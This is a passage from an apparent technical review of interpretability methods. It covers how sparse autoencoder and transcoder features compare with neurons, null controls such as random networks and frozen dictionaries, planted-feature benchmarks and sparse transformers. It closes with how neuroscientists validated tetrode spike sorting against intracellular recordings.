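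If a feature corresponds to something in the network, a second transcoder with different random starting weights should learn it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most SAE features fail this test. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner. Two SAEs with 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42%.

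Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same threshold to pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and checked how many of the recurring features were neuron features.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features among the recurring ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
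| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

With 256,000 features, 89% of the neuron features recurred, against about 3% of the others, so neuron features are much more reliable individually. Going from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 recurring features. Still, neuron features were slightly less than half of the features that recurred in the largest transcoder.

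These were top-$k$ transcoders, and the result changes with the training method. A JumpReLU transcoder, in which each feature learns its own activation threshold, had 67,000 recurring features out of 262,000 but only 13,000 neuron features. At least four fifths of its recurring features are therefore not copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not determine what they are. This is the clearest exception to their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

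The starting weights explain part of the instability. In a top-$k$ transcoder, training turned the encoders of neuron features almost at right angles to their random starting directions, while the other features still had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. Two runs that start with different random directions and move only partway from them will end with different features. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were ever active moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

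Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. In one such transcoder, 69% of features still failed the stricter criterion of 0.6 on both sides. A match in weights can therefore be left over from the starting point, so matches that arise from random starts are better evidence.

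A feature can also fail to recur even though both runs have found the same structure. Suppose one run learns three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

No feature from one run has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature from the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

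Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 top-$k$ SAEs on the residual stream and estimated how often each feature reappears in another run. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but the space they covered in one run fitted the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own space did. Some overlap between runs is expected, because this space takes up about 60% of the residual stream by a measure of effective dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable features.

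Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and the model's next-token loss much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. This result fits those of Shabalin and Piotrowski. But the stable features in Gerasimov's study came from the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons, so a feature can recur reliably without being defined as a copy of a neuron.

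Whether a feature recurs also depends on the kind of SAE. In the same layer of GPT-2, an SAE with ReLU and a penalty on activation had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, but its reconstruction was worse. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that SAEs of this type share more features between runs.

A feature can also be meaningful to a person without recurring. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature matched with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, yet the description predicted the original feature's activity well, with a detection score of 0.865. Such a feature may describe a real regularity in the text that the second SAE divided up differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activity in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of what the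 model uses.

### Line breaks and addition

Two earlier case studies had each described a mechanism in detail, one using features and the other using neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for corresponding neurons in the first case and corresponding features in the second.

Gurnee and colleagues had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are most active at particular distances from the start of a line. Together, these features help the model predict where the next line break will be. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same kind of features in Gemma 3 4B. They broke passages from *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and recorded how active each feature and neuron was at each position.

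Of the eight features in layer 20 selected for having the cleanest peaks, seven followed a single neuron whose activity peaked at the same position. The correlation between each feature's curve and its neuron's curve ranged from 0.44 to 0.98. At least one of the seven was not a neuron feature, because it matched its neuron's curve but not its weights. A looser search over all layers found 142 features with a peak, of which only 27 (19%) were neuron features. The experiment compared activity and weights, so it does not establish that these features control Gemma's line breaks.

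The addition case includes an intervention. Feucht and colleagues had traced two-number addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write into a 16-dimensional part of the layer's output. Setting them to zero lowers the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder with 131,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected every feature whose decoder has a large enough component in the same 16 dimensions. This gave 87 features, of which 63 had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with one of the neurons. They then subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's output:

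| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features most like the neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

Removing all 87 features lowers accuracy to 30.6%, nearly as large a fall as removing the neurons causes. Removing only the 63 that resemble neurons lowers it by 19 points. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone has no effect. That is uncertain, because once the 63 are gone, also removing the 24 lowers accuracy by another 45 points. The 24 may be a backup for the 63, or accuracy may collapse once the total change to the output is large enough. Subtracting twice the contributions of the 63 lowered accuracy to 43.7%, which is consistent with the second explanation.

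The selection also favoured a match, because Feucht and colleagues had chosen the 28 neurons by the rule used to select the features. Both groups therefore write strongly into the same 16 dimensions. The features' activity is a more independent check. Over all sums of two numbers from 1 to 99, the activity of the 63 features had an average correlation of 0.78 with that of their neurons.

### Where learned features do better

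In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had compared transcoders with neurons and reached the opposite conclusion. They set neuron activations below a threshold to zero and repeated this for many thresholds. Ordinary transcoders did substantially better than the thresholded neurons on every metric, and cross-layer transcoders did better still.

Shabalin and Piotrowski at first got the same result in Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the strongest neurons in each layer. They used two measures. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) compares the layer's reconstructed output with the true one. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always giving the average. The *KL divergence* measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the real MLPs. The neurons did badly on both, with an FVU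 above 1.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then added one trained matrix per layer, which adjusts the output of the remaining neurons before it enters the residual stream. With this correction, the neurons' KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, and the same happened in other models. The neurons' FVU stayed substantially higher than the transcoders'. The two measures can disagree because FVU counts errors in every direction of the output, including directions that later layers don't use. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what a transcoder learns improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

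However, the comparison was slightly uneven, because the correction was trained partly to lower the KL divergence, whereas the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct the layer's output. The same extra training might have improved the transcoders too. The correction also changes the directions in which the neurons write to the residual stream, so the units that won the comparison match the original neurons only in how they read from it.

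Some transcoders also kept an advantage over neurons in tracing circuits. The *replacement score* measures how much of the influence on the output passes through identified units instead of error terms. With 10 to 100 units per token, Google's transcoders for Gemma scored higher than neurons, but the top-$k$ transcoders did not. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves noted that circuits of neurons can give useful insights, and that stronger neuron activations are easier to interpret.

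That last observation affects how to measure readability. Shabalin and Piotrowski used *sort evaluations*, which Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly introduced in *Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning*. The test gives a language model ten texts that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more that activates one of the two, and the model must identify which. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, and a unit that responds to many unrelated things should be hard to tell apart from another.

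Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the ten texts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activation. Learned features are thus easier to interpret than neurons at weaker activations. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their tests measure only one notion of interpretability. For example, a neuron with two clear meanings could still be easy to tell from another neuron.

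Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons and grouped the texts that activate each one by which other neurons were active at the same time. Given ten texts from each of two groups, a language model assigned a further text to the right group 93% of the time. Grouping the texts by which transcoder feature was active gave about the same result, so a neuron's meanings can be separated without a transcoder.

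It can do so conveniently, though, as in the case of the word "red". Gemma 3 4B received a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word *krasnoe* and answered "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active on the Russian word, and none was dedicated to red:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red", but also to "transparent" and to words about display and visibility.
- Neuron 7405 responds to many colours and to the word "color".
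- Neuron 10102 responds to words that look or sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

One top-$k$ transcoder had two features that were weakly aligned with neuron 5039 and had only "red" among their strongest examples. The decoder of one of them is approximately

$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

where $n_i$ is the write direction of neuron $i$. This combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The feature in effect takes the neuron for "red" and "transparent" and uses the colour neuron to decide between them.

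This case comes from a single prompt, and the result again depends on which transcoder is used. In Google's transcoder for the same layer, only features that resemble the three neurons appeared in the circuit, and the copy of neuron 5039 was just as mixed as the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure whether such a combination functions as one unit in the model. This case and the two-word phrases, where transcoders did much better than neurons, are their main evidence that transcoders find concepts that no single neuron represents.

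### How near copies fit with the low correlations of 2024

In Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test SAEs on the residual stream, so we can only infer why the two results differ. Several differences between the studies probably contribute.

A transcoder has to reproduce the output of one layer of neurons, while a dictionary trained on the residual stream has to reconstruct the sum of many layers' outputs, including attention. A feature in the residual stream may therefore not come from any single neuron.

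The studies also counted features differently. Templeton and colleagues drew features at random, so a rarely active feature counted as much as a common one. The claim that neuron features make up over half of activity in the later layers gives more weight to common features. Neuron features are only 7.2% of the features in the later layers of Gemma 3 4B when each feature counts equally. A random sample of those features would consist mostly of ones that match no neuron, even though most features active on a given token do match one.

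Correlation can be low even for a near copy. For example, a gated neuron's strong activations might all have about the same size, with half of them positive and half negative. A feature that copies the positive activations but is active on only a third of them covers a sixth of the neuron's activity, so the correlation is about $\sqrt{1/6}$, or 0.41. If weak activations on other tokens make up half of the neuron's variance, the correlation drops to 0.29, below the 0.3 mark. The feature's encoder and decoder could still both have a cosine near 1 with the neuron's directions.

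## Controls with random networks, random dictionaries and planted features

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis tested many voxels, small blocks of the scanned brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. If a scan has 10,000 voxels and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 will seem to respond by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the whole scan produces 0.05 false positives on average.

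Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that several kinds of method have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These include saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered), probes, SAEs, searches for circuits, and interchange interventions, which test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm.

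In their own demonstration, they gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights. They correlated each principal component of each layer with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these. But a probe on the same activations did better than guessing, and no correction removes that result, because a random network carries information about sentiment. BERT starts by giving each word its own vector. Even when these vectors are random, "wonderful" and "dreadful" get different ones, so the average over a sentence depends on its words, and a probe can learn which words go with praise.

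### What a null has to imitate

A null should therefore contain everything that a method could exploit except the thing the researcher wants to claim. Different claims need different nulls:

| Null | What stays the same | What a higher real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among the examples | Network and activations | The activations are related to the labels |
| All weights random | Architecture, texts and method | Training the network made a difference |
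| Layers random, word vectors kept | The trained word vectors as well | The layers add something to the word vectors |
| SAE with random, fixed directions | The trained network | Learning the directions made a difference |

Wilam's scrambled prompts and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks both randomise the labels but keep the same network, so they don't show how much of a result comes from the network's training.

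Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works with any of these nulls. Apply the whole method to the real network and to $B$ random ones, and count how many of the random ones score at least as high as the real one. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real score, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so $p$ can fall below 0.05 with 20 networks.

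The test compared a trained BERT with 100 random copies on three probing tasks. On film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. BERT may still represent sentiment, because the probes were probably noisy, with only about 900 training sentences for 768 weights, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

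The remaining task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using probes on Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, and a probe on those vectors alone could explain about 45% of the variance in location. The trained layers raised this slightly, while the random layers lowered it to about 38% by the end of the network. In the last layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies, partly because the copies' scores varied so little. This makes the number of standard deviations a poor measure of how much geographic information the layers add.

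Beating a null also doesn't establish which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues argue that this is the deeper problem, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. For example, if two neurons are interchangeable, a circuit containing either one can beat every random network, and choosing between the two circuits requires further interventions on the trained network.

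### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of null to SAEs. They randomized Pythia models of many sizes in several ways, for example by drawing every parameter independently from a normal distribution. They then trained SAEs on the trained and the random models and compared the usual measures of quality. In many settings, reconstruction and automatic explanation scores were similar for both. This fits what Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model.

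Random word vectors suggest one way a feature from an untrained network can get a high interpretability score. If "bank" has its own vector, an SAE can learn a feature that is active only on that word. A language model will describe the feature as "the word 'bank'" and predict its activity almost perfectly. The high score is correct, since a person can understand the feature, but the network did not have to learn anything to produce it.

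SAEs can be defended on the same grounds. Text has structure before any network processes it, and random layers pass some of that structure on. Unlike the dead salmon, a random network therefore contains something to find, and readable features in it don't make a trained network's features false. The two networks could even have the same average score while only the trained one has a banking feature that is active on "lender", "deposit" and "overdraft".

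The defence is sound, but it means that a high average score is weak evidence about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues similarly call the common measures useful but insufficient. They recommend measuring how abstract the features are and making routine comparisons with random networks.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the residual stream halfway through Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

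- *Frozen decoder:* the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- *Frozen encoder:* the encoder vectors stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* each feature direction may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The soft-frozen version was added because an ordinary SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when its directions had barely moved. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

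Their sparse probes used only one feature per concept. In the causal editing test, they copied selected feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The editing score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts unchanged.

The table gives results for the BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number per token. On average, about 160 features are active per token.

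| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match the fully trained one. But their headline numbers use the best restricted version for each measure, and no single version achieves them all. For example, the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder version, which is much worse at causal editing.

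The soft-frozen SAE also came close on explanation scores, averaging 0.88 against 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. But this score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was trained freely. The frozen encoder is therefore the better null, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The soft-frozen directions are also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. It can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept the network uses. In some of their tests, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a transcoder feature as a copy of a neuron at that level. Raising the required cosine to 0.95 reduces the largest perpendicular component to 0.31. Variance explained then fell to 0.69, but causal editing scores fell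 only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64. This stricter version is better evidence that an SAE can do well on both tests without learning accurate directions.

Sparse probing shows most clearly why trained SAEs should be compared with random features as well as with guessing. The fully trained SAE reached an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for random encoder vectors and 0.50 for guessing. Choosing the best of 73,728 random features therefore gives 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The gap was slightly wider in a later layer of Gemma, where the fully trained SAE reached 0.81 and the frozen encoder 0.72.

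In that later layer and in Llama 3 8B, all the causal editing scores were between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. The restricted SAEs match the fully trained ones there mainly because none of them can edit the facts.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the fully trained SAEs were better than each restricted version, using three random starts for each. The difference was significant in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Chance would produce one or two significant differences in 30. With only three runs each, the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that the restricted versions are as good as the fully trained SAEs. Full training improves the results, but the gain over the restricted versions is much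 smaller than the gain over guessing.

### How an SAE can explain the variance and miss the features

Nobody knows the correct features in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. These planted features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation vector was the sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. Every SAE was given the right number of features and the right average number of active ones. In the first test, a planted feature counted as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

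When all the planted features were equally common, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. A plain top-$k$ SAE recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them.

An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well with the wrong directions partly because it has so many of them. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for $0.35^2$, or 12%, of its squared length. If each further direction does equally well on what is left, 20 directions leave $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, unexplained. A procedure that picked random directions this way for each input could therefore explain over 90% of the variance. An SAE's encoder does worse because it has to select all its directions in a single step, but a good reconstruction still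 doesn't require the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some planted features far more common than others, as they probably are in real networks. All four types of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance. The top-$k$ SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

An SAE can explain most of the variance in its inputs while recovering few of the planted features. Suppose there are ten planted features at right angles, each with a strength of 1 when active. One is active on half of all inputs and the other nine on 1% each. The common feature contributes a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the nine rare ones together contribute $9 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.09$. An SAE that learns only the common feature therefore explains 74% of the variance but recovers 10% of the features.

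Counting every feature equally also makes the SAEs look worse than they would if common features counted for more. With the frequencies used in this test, the most common 7% to 9% of features produce 50% to 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. An SAE that misses the rest may describe typical text adequately but would be poor at finding a rare behaviour.

The planted features in these tests were independent of one another, whereas real concepts often occur together. *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, adds such correlations. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four types of SAE on it and measured how closely the nearest learned direction matches each planted feature, on average. These are the results when the SAEs could use 100 features per input:

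| SAE | Variance explained | Average cosine with the nearest learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The order is similar to before, and an SAE can again explain 89% of the variance with directions that match the planted ones poorly. The average cosine needs its own random baseline, because a dictionary of 3,200 random directions would score about 0.35 in the 100-dimensional test.

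Planted features allow an exact count of hits and misses, which no test on a real language model can provide. But the experimenter has to choose how many features there are, how often they occur and how they are arranged. No network uses the planted features to compute an output, so these tests also cannot show whether an SAE would find the features that matter most to a network's output.

### Networks with readable neurons

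Another approach is to train a language model whose own neurons can serve as a reference. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight largest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, the write weights of the active neurons.

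The neurons are also fairly easy to describe. One responds to loud noises, for example, and another to the moral at the end of a story. The neurons' average explanation score was 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.67 for one with the same number of neurons per layer. Both comparison models were trained, so the result does not show how a sparse network with random weights would score.

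Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer of this network to test them against known neurons. Each had the right number of features and the right number of active ones. The SAE's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average cosine between a neuron's write weights and the nearest feature direction was 0.47. The transcoder's error was 0.010 and its average cosine was 0.71. Random directions would give about 0.24 in this 256-dimensional space.

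This result counts against the SAE because its central assumption holds exactly here. Every output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, and the SAE was large enough to represent the whole list. The transcoder's design is closer to the layer's, which could explain its advantage, but it also did better with four or 16 active features and with other ways of choosing them. A transcoder has to predict from the layer's input which neurons become active, so it needs more than a convenient set of output directions. The result is consistent with the many near copies of neurons found in Gemma's transcoders.

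The same network also shows how polysemantic neurons can arise. The researchers trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each neuron in the smaller layer combined about 150 sparse ones. One combined four unrelated neurons, including one that promotes words for body parts after "own" and another that promotes expressions of time after "upon". The cosine similarity between the smaller layer's neuron weights and the corresponding weighted average of sparse neurons' weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings. Because the parts of these polysemantic neurons are known, they can be used to check methods for separating them.

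### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. On 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with a similar loss.

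One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is active on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. These parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. One could use such a circuit to check whether a probe for the type of quotation mark finds the neuron the network uses.

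Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. To decide how many brackets must close a list, one of their models averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05. A long nested list should therefore look like a flat one to the model, and the model does close long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in a comment makes it use too many. This is strong evidence for the circuit, because the researchers used it to correctly predict behaviour that they had not used to find it. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar method.

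Gao and colleagues connected the two kinds of model more directly by training a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

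Sparse networks have limits as a reference. The children's-story model is tiny and has little to represent beyond simple grammar and plot. The weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and some of their neurons still have several meanings, especially in harder tasks. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple.

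Training for sparsity also pushes a network towards the kind of structure that SAEs and circuit searches assume, and an ordinary model may organise its computation differently. Failure on a sparse network therefore casts serious doubt on a method, but a method that succeeds there may still fail on an ordinary model.

### Whether better dictionaries would pass

The top-$k$ SAE recovered planted features well, which suggests that the problem is with particular designs rather than SAEs in general. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues doubt this, because restricted top-$k$ SAEs also scored close to fully trained ones on Gemma's activations. They infer that the good recovery depended on the artificial data. This inference is weak by their own argument, because if the usual measures don't show whether an SAE has found the right features, similar scores don't show that the top-$k$ SAE missed them.

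The size of the advantage depends on the data, since the same design recovered 99.9% of features when all were equally common but only 43% when their frequencies varied. Transcoders may be a more promising alternative, given their results on the Sparse Transformer, but Korznikov and colleagues did not test frozen versions of them.

Another reply is that an SAE may represent a concept with a group of features instead of one. Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label and steer features one at a time, so a dictionary whose features work only in groups would not justify that practice. They also trained probes on five features instead of one. In the middle layer of Gemma, this raised the score of the fully trained BatchTopK SAE from 0.72 to 0.85 and that of the best restricted version from 0.69 to 0.80. The gap grew from 0.03 to 0.05, which gives the reply some support, but random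 parts still account for most of the score.

For new designs, they recommend training all three restricted versions on the same data, repeating the runs with several random starts, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. The layer's own neurons would also be a useful baseline. They need no dictionary training, and scoring them on the same tests would show whether the learned features do better than the neurons.

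## How neuroscientists check indirect recordings against single cells

Brain cells signal with spikes, which are voltage pulses lasting about a millisecond. The surest way to record a cell's spikes is to place a fine glass pipette inside the cell or against its membrane, but this works for only one or a few cells at a time. To study many cells at once, neuroscientists use wires that pick up several cells together, proteins that glow when a cell is active, or scanners that measure blood flow. These methods are indirect, and researchers have checked each against recordings of single cells.

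### Which cell fired which spike

A wire in brain tissue picks up spikes from every active cell nearby. Spike sorting assigns these spikes to cells. Software detects the spikes and describes each one by a few numbers for its height and shape. A person or a program then groups similar spikes, and each group should contain the spikes of one cell. A tetrode, a bundle of four wires, makes sorting easier because a spike looks larger on the wires closest to the cell that fired it.

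A sorted group of spikes can include spikes from other cells, which lowers its precision, and can miss some of the right cell's spikes, which lowers its recall. For example, a cell might fire 1,000 spikes, and its sorted group might contain 900, of which 810 come from that cell. The precision is then 810/900, or 90%, and the recall is 810/1,000, or 81%.

Harris, Henze and colleagues (2000) were the first to measure these error rates, in *Accuracy of Tetrode Spike Separation as Determined by Simultaneous Intracellular and Extracellular Measurements*. In anaesthetised rats, they placed a pipette inside a cell of the hippocampus while a tetrode recorded the same cell from outside. The pipette recording showed exactly when the cell fired. They counted a tetrode spike as matched if it came within 0.25 milliseconds of the time predicted from the pipette recording.

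They recorded 33 cells this way and chose six recordings that had enough spikes and covered a range of difficulty. These came from three of the cells. Nine people sorted the tetrode data by hand, though not everyone sorted every recording. The researchers also tried AutoClass, a general program for grouping data, and had a person merge its groups where several seemed to belong to one cell.

| Recording | Precision, by hand | Recall, by hand | Precision, AutoClass and a person | Recall, AutoClass and a person |
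|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 83.3% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 4 (cell fires in bursts) | 88.3% | 83.8% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| 6 | 95.6% | 78.1% | 95.7% | 92.5% |

People who sorted the spikes by hand got very different results, which the averages don't show. In one person's group for recording 1, 31.2% of the spikes were false, but only 1.9% of the cell's spikes were missing. In another person's group, 3.8% were false and 26.7% of the cell's spikes were missing. On recording 4, the proportion of false spikes ranged from 1.2% to 43.4%. One person split that cell's bursts into two groups and so missed 67.3% of its spikes. Harris and colleagues left that result out of the average.

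### Where the sorting errors came from

The errors could have come from the people or from the data, since no method can separate spikes that look identical. Harris and colleagues therefore estimated the best accuracy anyone could achieve. They described each spike with 12 numbers, three for each wire, which made it a point in 12-dimensional space. A program given the right answers from the pipette searched for the ellipsoid that best enclosed the cell's spikes. It used half of the spikes for the search and tested the result on the other half.

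By this standard, people did about as well as an ellipsoid that used only the height of the spikes, even though they also had information about shape. This is probably because they drew their boundaries on two-dimensional plots. In 46 of 48 sortings, the false spikes were on average farther from the centre of the group in the full 12-dimensional space than the missed spikes. A better boundary would have excluded many of the false spikes and included many of the missed ones.

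AutoClass uses all 12 dimensions at once, and with a person's corrections it came close to the estimated optimum. It clearly did better than the average person on all six recordings. Harris and colleagues write that it beat every person on all six, but on recording 3 one person had 1.4% false and 1.3% missed spikes, a lower total than AutoClass's 0.0% and 3.5%.

Some errors had biological causes. A cell's spikes shrink during a burst, so its later spikes can end up in another group. Errors also rose sharply during ripples, brief periods when many cells in the hippocampus fire together. In recording 1, both kinds of error reached 50% in these periods, and most of the increase came from false spikes. Spikes from different cells overlap during ripples, and some otherwise silent cells fire. These cells fire too rarely to form their own groups, so their spikes end up in other cells' groups.

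There are many such silent cells. Henze, Borhegyi and colleagues (2000), in *Intracellular features predicted by extracellular recordings in the hippocampus in vivo*, estimated that 60 to 100 cells near a tetrode should produce spikes large enough to separate, yet researchers typically find about six. The average error rate across a recording can be far too low for a study of synchronous firing, because the errors are concentrated in the periods being studied.

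The paired recordings also revealed a weakness in a common check that doesn't require a pipette. After a spike, a cell cannot fire again for about two milliseconds, so two spikes closer together than that must come from different cells. Researchers plot how often spikes follow one another at each interval and look for an empty gap at the shortest intervals. In recording 4, the gap looked nearly empty for one group of spikes even though 43.4% of them were false. The cell fired in bursts, which produced such tall peaks on either side of the gap that the false spikes inside it were hard to see.

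The firing rate in the gap just after a spike should be compared with the rate at long intervals. Harris and colleagues simulated two bursting cells that each fired 2.5 times a second, and treated their spikes as coming from one cell. Just after one cell spikes, only the other can fire, so the rate is 2.5 spikes a second. At long intervals both can fire, so the rate is 5. The rate in the gap is therefore half the long-interval rate, whereas for a single cell it would be zero. Cells that fire rarely may not produce enough spikes for this comparison.

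These results gave researchers a reason besides speed to let programs do most of the sorting. They also supported tetrodes over single wires, since sorting with even the best single wire typically produced about twice the error of sorting with all four. But the numbers come from three cells in one brain area under anaesthesia. Harris and colleagues expected more false spikes in the neocortex, where neighbouring cells often fire together.

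### Ten spike sorters on the same recordings

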